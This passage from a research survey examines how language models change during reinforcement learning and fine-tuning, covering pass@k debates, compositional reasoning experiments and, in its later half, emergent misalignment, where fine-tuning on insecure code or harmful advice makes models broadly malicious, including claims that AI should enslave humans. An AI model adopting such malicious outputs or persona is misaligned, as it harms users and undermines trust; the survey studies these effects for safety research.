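The researchers also found that about 86 per cent of the total strengthening of features happened before step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, which is hard to reconcile with "gradual". The checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether the strengthening was steady over those 50 steps or finished within ten. Accuracy later plateaued because the learning rate was scheduled to decay. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy rose again, reaching 40.8 per cent without the format requirement, compared with 30.0 per cent for the original model. The plateau fails the fourth test because it ended when the researchers changed the learning rate.

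Much of the early change looks like re-weighting. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy under strict formatting from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5. A similar intervention worked less well for arithmetic. Deleting a set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, but activating them in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the original model.

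That persistence would be worth tracking across checkpoints, because the measurements of gradual change could easily miss it. Du and colleagues took those measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The dictionary also leaves slightly more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained. The changes were only partly consistent across four training algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.42 between runs.

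Token probabilities also seem to change steadily. A different team, Wang, Liu and colleagues, tracked them in a fixed set of reasoning texts in their research on linear dynamics in RLVR. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely, even though all three are on the other team's list of planning phrases. For most tokens, a straight line explained about 80 per cent of the variation in log-probability over time. This is weaker evidence against sudden change than it sounds, because a straight line would explain 75 per cent of the variation even if the log-probability changed in a single jump halfway through the run. The tokens that changed most tended to fit a line better, which is evidence against large jumps.

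Park and colleagues mapped the circuit of attention heads behind a model's answers to competition problems every 100 training steps. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, about half of the new heads appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. By step 2,500, the circuit contained only one new head. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads to the circuit and removes those that don't help.

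The turnover could also be an artefact. A head whose score is close to the cut-off will drop in and out of the circuit even if its role barely changes. The method also compared answers that began in different ways, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the", so the circuits may partly reflect how a model starts its answer. It is also unclear what the heads do. When the researchers strengthened the new heads from an early circuit in another GRPO run by 30 per cent in the original model, its MATH score rose from 56 to 60, but halving the heads' strength raised it to 63.

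A GRPO run on Llama-3.2-1B comes closest to showing a developmental stage. Many more attention heads became active after step 500, mostly in the early and middle layers, although the objective had not changed. Park and colleagues suggest that the weaker model was acquiring broader skills, but they describe this as a correlation. They did not link the increase to a particular change in behaviour, and the increase would have to recur with other seeds to count as a stage.

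## Whether reinforcement learning builds strategies the base model lacks

Checkpoints can show when a model changes during RLVR, but not whether it learns to do something the base model couldn't. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR produces new abilities, partly because they mean different things by "new".

### What "new" could mean

A new answer is a correct solution to a problem that the base model failed in every attempt researchers allowed it. A new combination joins skills the base model already had in a way the base model did not. A new mechanism is a set of internal components that performs a computation no part of the base model performed.

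Training can give a model new answers, new combinations of steps or new mechanisms, and one can appear without the others. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises accuracy to 95 per cent per step, the model succeeds 36 per cent of the time. It reaches a new answer using the same steps, and training may only have made old mechanisms more reliable. If the model instead learns to do two steps at once, it has a new combination, even on short problems it could already solve. If it stops looking up sums in a memorised table and starts carrying digits, it has a new mechanism, though its answers may not change.

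Only a new mechanism contradicts the re-weighting view. Most of the dispute has been about new answers, because they are the easiest to count.

### Measuring with pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Since nobody knows p, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then estimate

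pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in 1,024, the estimate of pass@128 is 12.5 per cent, because one choice in eight includes the correct answer. Putting p = 1/1,024 into the first formula gives 11.8 per cent, and that shortcut is too low on average.

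When k equals n, the pass@k estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of the curve is often its noisiest part.

### The evidence that RLVR narrows what a model can reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

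The researchers also followed one GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by only about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. So the narrowing in this run came mainly from continuing to train after the large gains in pass@1 were over.

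Individual problems show the same pattern. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, because the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's answers. This evidence is much weaker, since they tested only two problems and perplexity averages over tokens. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 0.7 per cent. The base model could give such an answer a low perplexity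 and still almost never write it.

Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after RLVR on several benchmarks. At the sampling budgets they used, the number of questions for which a verified solution was lost exceeded the number for which one was gained. Some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied, so uncertainty over tokens is a poor guide to how many solutions a model can reach.

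### Finite sampling and lucky guesses

A model that fails a problem a thousand times may still have some chance of solving it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows formally that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, however small. The paper proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a given proportion of attempts. For example, a model that solves each problem once in 100 attempts on average has almost perfect pass@1024, but would score zero if the threshold were half of attempts.

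Yue and colleagues accept that success would be meaningless if it took an astronomically large number of attempts, and reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is practical to run. Their reply is fair if the question is whether reinforcement learning produces new answers, but it leaves open whether a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts already has the strategy in any useful sense.

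Limited sampling during training may also explain the losses. If the base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, but a training group of eight answers has only an 8 per cent chance of containing a success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model to show that training can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. It predicts that the losses will be concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves.

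Another objection is that base models can get right answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a solution as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

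Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for guessing, on a much smaller scale. Among the hardest school mathematics problems their base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did 5 of 6 on AIME. They also found the same narrowing in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

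Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But GRPO can only reinforce reasoning that the model has already sampled, so the theorem describes re-weighting. In their training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily from the earliest steps, with no sign of a separate stage.

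### Longer training and the position in 2026

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides are right about different parts of a run, because early training exploits what already works and may narrow the model's reach, while prolonged training can widen it. The evidence on prolonged training is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites ProRL, a long-running experiment that kept extending a model's reach on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. In the run in the table above, longer training narrowed the model's reach.

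However, overall scores can conceal gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during ordinary RLVR while others stopped being solvable. With updates restricted to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues found much the same in November 2026. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench was 68.8 per cent before training and 69.9 after 512 steps on hard problems only. Training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4, and training on all problems lowered it to 67.9. When they continued the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell overall but rose steadily on problems the original model had never solved.

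Some of that rise could come from how the researchers chose the problems. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail 128 times in a row 53 per cent of the time, so the original model would also solve some of these problems if it were retested. But retesting alone wouldn't produce a steady increase over training, and training on the full dataset helped much less on these problems.

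The two sides' measurements are now largely consistent. RLVR on familiar mathematics often reduces the total number of problems a model can solve at all, even though it makes some new ones solvable. On tasks where the base model nearly always fails, there are few solvable problems to lose. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), for example, a vision-language model had to find its way through mazes. Before training, it never solved a maze of five or more steps in up to 512 attempts, and afterwards it could solve mazes of about six steps. The paper treats the earlier failures as a total absence of valid solutions in the base model, which is too strong, since 512 failures are compatible with a success rate of about one in 200.

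Researchers still disagree about what the new answers consist of. With models pretrained on web text, nobody can check whether a strategy was already in the data, so several groups have built their own pretraining data.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language of 20 letters for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, which is titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. Each letter can expand into one of up to three strings, and each string contracts back to exactly one letter. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of expansions and contractions that applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model received an expanded string and had to contract it back to the letter it came from.

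The reward depended only on the final letter and on the format, which required each step to start from the previous step's result. An illegal rewrite could therefore still earn a reward. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and applying one rule at a time took more than that on all but the easiest problems, so the model had to find shortcuts.

The model used two legal kinds of contraction that combine rules in a single step. A macro contraction combines successive rules. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", a macro turns "bae" straight into "a". A parallel contraction applies two unrelated rules at once. Single-rule contractions dominated successful answers at first. Macros began to increase at about iteration 5,000 and overtook single rules at about 12,500, and parallel contractions became common later still. The model discovered new macros at the highest rate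 at about iteration 10,000, and by the end it was mostly reusing earlier ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and then learns to imitate the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It tried plenty of shortcuts, many of them illegal. The reason is that it copies everything in a successful answer, including steps that did nothing useful. GRPO also learns from failures. If n of G answers succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO pushes the use of that step up or down according to the sign of

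k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an illegal rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The rewrite's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it trains the model to repeat the rewrite.

This experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of rules, because no single step in pretraining was a macro, but it is weaker evidence that it produced answers the pretrained model could not reach. In 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the lowest difficulty, 3 and 1 at the next two levels, and none of the 32 at the two highest. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved some of the hardest problems within 16 attempts. But the token limit ruled out the obvious method of applying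 one rule at a time, and with more room the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems that way.

The order of events resembles the two phases that Wang, Xu and colleagues inferred from phrases in mathematical answers. Here, every step has the advantage of a definite type. The curves average three runs, and the reward and mix of problems stayed fixed. The shift to macros would still need a matching change inside the network to count as a developmental stage.

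The shift also depended on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, the model never reliably learned macros. Making contractions more frequent without chaining them together didn't help. Apparently, reinforcement learning could compress sustained reduction only if the base model had already been trained on some of it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. They tested it on problems that all required shortcuts, with 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts. The SFT model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

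The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model had not memorised strings. It also replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in 7 of 9 cases, though training had never required that shortcut. It did not use the absorption law, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of the 11 circuits where the law applied. Absorption is a standard textbook rule, but it differs in structure from the shortcuts the model had learned. This counts against the possibility that Qwen was recalling textbook rules, which it could have done because its pretraining data surely covered Boolean algebra.

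### When reinforcement learning extends ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, asked which conditions make such gains possible. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

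On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence", because the base model could sometimes solve problems of that length. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. The gain extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed to solve.

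They also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school in place of a zoo, with all examples from that setting limited to two operations. When these examples made up none or 0.1 per cent of the data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer to the second setting. At 1 per cent, it transferred even to problems of 20 operations, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60 per cent. Mid-training, which added next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning, improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone with the same amount of compute.

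These answers are new, and the solutions chain together more operations than any in pretraining. But a longer chain is only a modestly new way to combine operations, and much of the gain could come from making each operation more reliable, as in the 20-step example.

Studies of other tasks suggest that a model learns to combine skills only if it has already had some practice at combining them or is rewarded for doing so. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together, which the training data had excluded. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three rose to 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems.

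*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems of three to five parts if SFT had included two-part problems, but produced no improvement if SFT had taught only the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine separate skills, and the disagreement is unresolved.

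The structure of a combination affects how soon a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before those that formed one long chain. They also learned to use arrangements that were absent from their training.

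### Testing for a new mechanism

None of these experiments shows what happened inside the network, and a model's written steps are an unreliable guide to it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a chess model first learned to predict the best move directly. Reinforcement learning then led it to write reasoning that didn't match the moves it chose.

The few direct measurements mostly favour re-weighting. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked small models learning noughts and crosses through GRPO, and found that training changed which features dominated the middle layers without adding or removing information about the game. It took measurements every 300 steps, at the last token of the prompt, so they would miss a circuit that operates only while the model writes its reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes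 the final output distribution but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Zhou developed a more general test of whether a change in a model's late layers works with the base model's early layers. Zhou cut a base model and its post-trained version at the same depth, usually about 60 per cent of the way up, and ran all four combinations of early and late layers. At the first token where the two models disagree, the test measures how much the post-trained late layers favour the post-trained model's choice, first with the base model's early layers and then with their own. The interaction is the second value minus the first.

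If the late layers have a large effect and the interaction is near zero, the base model's early layers already supply what the new late layers need. This fits re-weighting well, though the late layers could still contain a new mechanism that uses information the base model already computed. A positive interaction means the new late layers work better with the early layers trained alongside them. That rules out the simplest form of re-weighting, in which training changes only how the late layers use an unchanged early computation.

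An interaction between early and late changes doesn't show that a new mechanism exists. Suppose the output is the product of an early signal and a late gain, both equal to 1, and training doubles both. Doubling the gain adds 1 to the output with the old signal and 2 with the new one. The interaction is the difference between these increases, which is 1, even though training only increased a signal and a gain that already existed.

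Zhou found both patterns among models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Figures are in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities.

| Post-trained model | Interaction on 1,400 mixed prompts |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics SFT) | −0.54 |
| Tülu after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | +1.39 |
| Tülu after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tülu after RLVR | +2.20 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers moved the score by 3.43 with the base model's early layers and 3.28 with OpenMath2's own, so this large learned change barely depended on changes to the early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, the late layers' average effect was 0.76 with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with the instruction-tuned model's. The three Tülu models come from successive steps of one pipeline, but Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to individual steps.

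In a controlled experiment, Zhou used LoRA to train models to give the same answers in four formats. Some models received the request in ordinary words and others through invented codes. The codes raised the interaction by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the interaction was higher with codes in all six pairs of runs. Two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction, so a new code doesn't always make the late layers depend on the early ones. But the result shows that two models can learn identical answers and organise the computation differently, so counting correct answers can't distinguish them.

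This controlled experiment used supervised training, so it provides little evidence about RLVR. A closer test would apply the four combinations to the grammar model from before and after iteration 12,500, at the tokens where it writes a macro. A near-zero interaction would suggest that the pretrained early layers already supplied what macros need. If the interaction were positive, researchers would know where to look for a circuit that passes the result of one rule to the next, but they would still have to check that the pretrained model lacked it.

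## Sudden changes during narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it broadly misaligned, so that it gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some report that it begins with an abrupt change inside the model.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code in examples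 where the user asked for it.

### A direction that turns during training

Fine-tuning on insecure code produces a weak version of the effect in open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 33 per cent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore used three datasets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. Qwen models with 32 billion parameters then gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time, and under 1 per cent of their answers were incoherent. The misalignment also spread well beyond the training topic, as about 90 per cent of the misaligned answers from the extreme-sports model weren't about sport.

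All nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested became misaligned to some degree, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They then looked for the smallest change that would still work, and found that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1 was enough. It altered one matrix in layer 24 of a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. If h is the input to that matrix, the adapter adds

s(a·h)b

to the layer's output, where a and b are trained vectors and s is a fixed scaling factor. The vector a determines how strongly each input triggers the adapter, and b is the direction the adapter adds. With a higher learning rate and scaling factor than usual, this produced misaligned answers 9.5 per cent of the time for sport, 16 per cent for medicine and 21.5 per cent for finance.

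With so few trained numbers, researchers can follow the adapter's path step by step. Turner and colleagues report that its direction rotates sharply over a short span of steps, and that misaligned behaviour sets in at a corresponding point. They measure the rotation at step t by taking the adapter vector v five steps earlier and five steps later, subtracting its current value from both, and computing the cosine between the results:

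cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t)).

A straight path gives a cosine of −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. Two random moves in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so if the vector is barely moving and noise dominates, the cosine will rise towards 0 without any real turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, guarded against this by ignoring very short moves when they tried to reproduce the result. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. They used a scaling factor of 256 for the rank-1 adapter. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model score them from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment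 and above 50 for coherence.

The rank-1 adapter turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase. In the later phases, the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Rao and colleagues also report that the turn at step 200 didn't match the misalignment scores. However, the scores they cite come from a rank-32 run, not the rank-1 run, so this is weak evidence against a link between the turn and misalignment.

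Rao and colleagues traced another sudden change largely to the length of the training answers. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound advice, and it stayed aligned through the next round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

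### Whether the rank-1 constraint explains the turn

A rank-1 adapter can change direction during training even if the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix stays constant. Suppose gradient descent pushes the matrix towards two changes. One adds direction u₁ when the input contains v₁, and the other, a third as strong, adds u₂ when the input contains v₂. (Here u₁ is perpendicular to u₂, and v₁ to v₂.) Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent would move the matrix in a straight line, making both changes in the ratio 3 to 1.

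A rank-1 adapter has only one a and one b, which depend on each other like the weights in the earlier two-weight example. If b starts at zero and a starts as a random vector with an overlap of 0.01 with v₁ and 0.05 with v₂, then after training time τ (in suitable units), b has a component of 0.01 sinh(3τ) along u₁ and 0.05 sinh(τ) along u₂.

| τ | Component along u₁ | Component along u₂ | Angle between b and u₂ |
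|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 31° |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 39° |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 60° |
| 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.106 | 77° |
| 2 | 2.017 | 0.181 | 85° |

The adapter's random starting point lies mostly along the weaker direction, and the adapter then turns towards the stronger one. If u₁ were a direction that produced malicious answers, behaviour would really change as b turned, but the timing would come from the shape of the adapter. Developers use Adam, which would alter the details.

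The constraint may not be the whole explanation, because Rao and colleagues also saw a spike in gradient size near step 200 of a rank-32 run, though they call it spurious. An unusual batch of data at that point could have affected both runs. Training at several ranks with the data in different orders would help separate these explanations.

Emergent misalignment itself doesn't require low-rank fine-tuning. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* proposes that LoRA's constraints may push models towards broad changes in personality. But when Turner and colleagues trained all the weights of the same 14-billion-parameter model, it gave misaligned answers up to 36 per cent of the time after one pass through the data. Gemma 3 12B needed three passes to reach 10 per cent. These rates were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether the misalignment appeared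 suddenly.

### Whether learning-rate warm-up explains it

Developers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, and a change that coincided with the end of this warm-up would fail the fourth working test. Warm-up can be very short in this kind of experiment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used five steps. A warm-up that short couldn't directly cause a turn near step 200, but a long one could delay it. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues varied the warm-up to check.

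The closest evidence concerns the end result of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The schedule may still affect how sharply misalignment appears during training.

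### How suddenly misalignment appears in other runs

Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training on secure or insecure code, with five random seeds and a checkpoint every 10 steps. Besides sampling answers, they measured the log-probability that the model assigned to misaligned choices, which can reveal changes too small to alter its answers. These log-probabilities changed quickly at first on both datasets, so the early shift wasn't specific to insecure code. The two groups began to separate at a fairly clear point, after about 40 steps, but without a jump. Models trained on insecure code then moved steadily towards misaligned choices, while those trained on secure code levelled off or moved away from them.

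Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found a sharper change in a much larger model in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code for about 40 steps, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the two copies were about equally aligned until step 8, after which the alignment of the copy trained on insecure code fell sharply. By step 8, that copy had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. The seven runs that became misaligned had also learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the time their alignment began to fall.

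Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid misalignment by stopping fine-tuning early. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite, because in their runs the model kept improving at the task after misalignment began. The disagreement may come partly from the measurements, since Schreiber and Goldstein treat a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the control isn't statistically significant, and a slow drift could go undetected by that test for some time.

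The training data also matter. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39 per cent of the progress on the task. No run could keep 90 per cent of the task performance without becoming misaligned. Medical advice is closer to their test questions about safety and harm, so the model does not have to generalise as far.

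Like exact-match accuracy, a scoring threshold can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average falls steadily from 50 to 40, 30 and 20, the share of answers below 30 goes from 2 per cent to 16, 50 and 84. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that reported rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. It also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly across eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. A single curve of the overall rate could therefore combine several changes that happen at different times.

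### The order of harmful traits

Park, Chauhan and Liu (*Emergent Misalignment*, ICLR workshop, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly flawed and a strongly flawed version. Every two steps, a language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers separately for hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (an active wish to harm or manipulate).

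On flawed medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score was 31 out of 100 on mildly flawed data and 47 on strongly flawed data. On flawed mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60 but the malice score stayed below 1. Both scores stayed near zero on clean data.

Park and colleagues say that hallucination comes 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps) before malice on medical data, and propose using it as an early warning. But the onsets they report are only 6 to 7 checkpoints (12 to 14 steps) apart. They don't define the longer interval, and it can't easily be the distance between the peaks, since hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and malice between 15 and 40. Hallucination clearly starts first in these runs, but how far ahead it starts is uncertain.

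They suggest that hallucination comes first because the base model can already make things up and fine-tuning only has to remove a restraint, whereas malice requires overturning safety training. A simpler explanation is that flawed medical answers teach false claims directly, while malice is a side effect. A fixed kernel could also produce this order, so the order doesn't show that the model passed through two stages. *Emergent Misalignment* itself describes misalignment as something that "evolves gradually".

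Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs showed the opposite order. Misalignment appeared at 39 per cent progress on average, and the models that also became less truthful did so only at about 88 per cent. The study measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA rather than a hallucination score, so the two results may concern different traits. In the code runs, only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both problems. A warning based on untruthfulness would have missed some misaligned models and falsely flagged others that were not misaligned.

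### The four tests

The rotation of the rank-1 adapter happens within a bounded interval, so it passes the first working test. The evidence on the second test is mixed, because Turner and colleagues found a matching change in behaviour but Rao and colleagues didn't. Park and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their sequence of traits fails the first test.

The evidence on whether these changes recur is mixed. Rao and colleagues saw no comparable turn when they returned to training on risky advice, but the adapter had already been through two rounds of training, so this wasn't a repeat of the same run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds. One of these, Qwen3-235B, was still safe at step 24 with one seed but stayed safe only until step 12 with the other. This difference in timing is compatible with a developmental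 stage, but the three models that became misaligned with only one seed are harder to reconcile with one.

On the fourth test, the data and the objective stay fixed within each run, but the effect of warm-up remains unchecked.

### Whether fine-tuning builds the direction or finds it

The rank-1 experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning re-weighted mechanisms already in the post-trained model rather than building a new one. The adapter can only add one direction to one layer, so the 24 frozen layers above it must already contain whatever turns that direction into malicious answers. More than 99.5 per cent of the answers remained coherent, which suggests that the unfamiliar direction did not simply disrupt those layers. The experiment does not show whether the existing mechanisms date from pretraining.

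Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace it further back. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active on test questions after harmful fine-tuning. They call the most influential one a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. They could sometimes use the feature to detect harmful training before sampled answers showed a problem, so behaviour may lag behind the internal change.

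Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it with a grader that rewarded bad advice. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature analysis in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature to a model fine-tuned on good advice produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Random features that had also shifted during fine-tuning almost never had this effect. But how much a feature shifted didn't predict how much misalignment it caused, and some features that caused misalignment couldn't remove it, so finding a feature that can cause misalignment doesn't show that fine-tuning causes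 it through the same feature.

The method is also biased towards features that existed before fine-tuning, because a dictionary built from pretraining data has no entry for a direction that fine-tuning creates and can describe it only as a mixture of existing entries. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning both shifts the model towards a darker persona and damages its ability to keep its personas distinct.

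Betley and colleagues found that a base model trained on insecure code also became misaligned, at a higher rate than its post-trained counterpart. Ordinary post-training therefore isn't needed to produce the tendency. They had to put the test questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code. As a result, some of its answers were hard to distinguish from the insecure code it had learned to write.

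These results favour the view that fine-tuning selects a direction that was already available. The adapter learns a new a, which determines which inputs trigger the behaviour, but that counts as re-weighting.

### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

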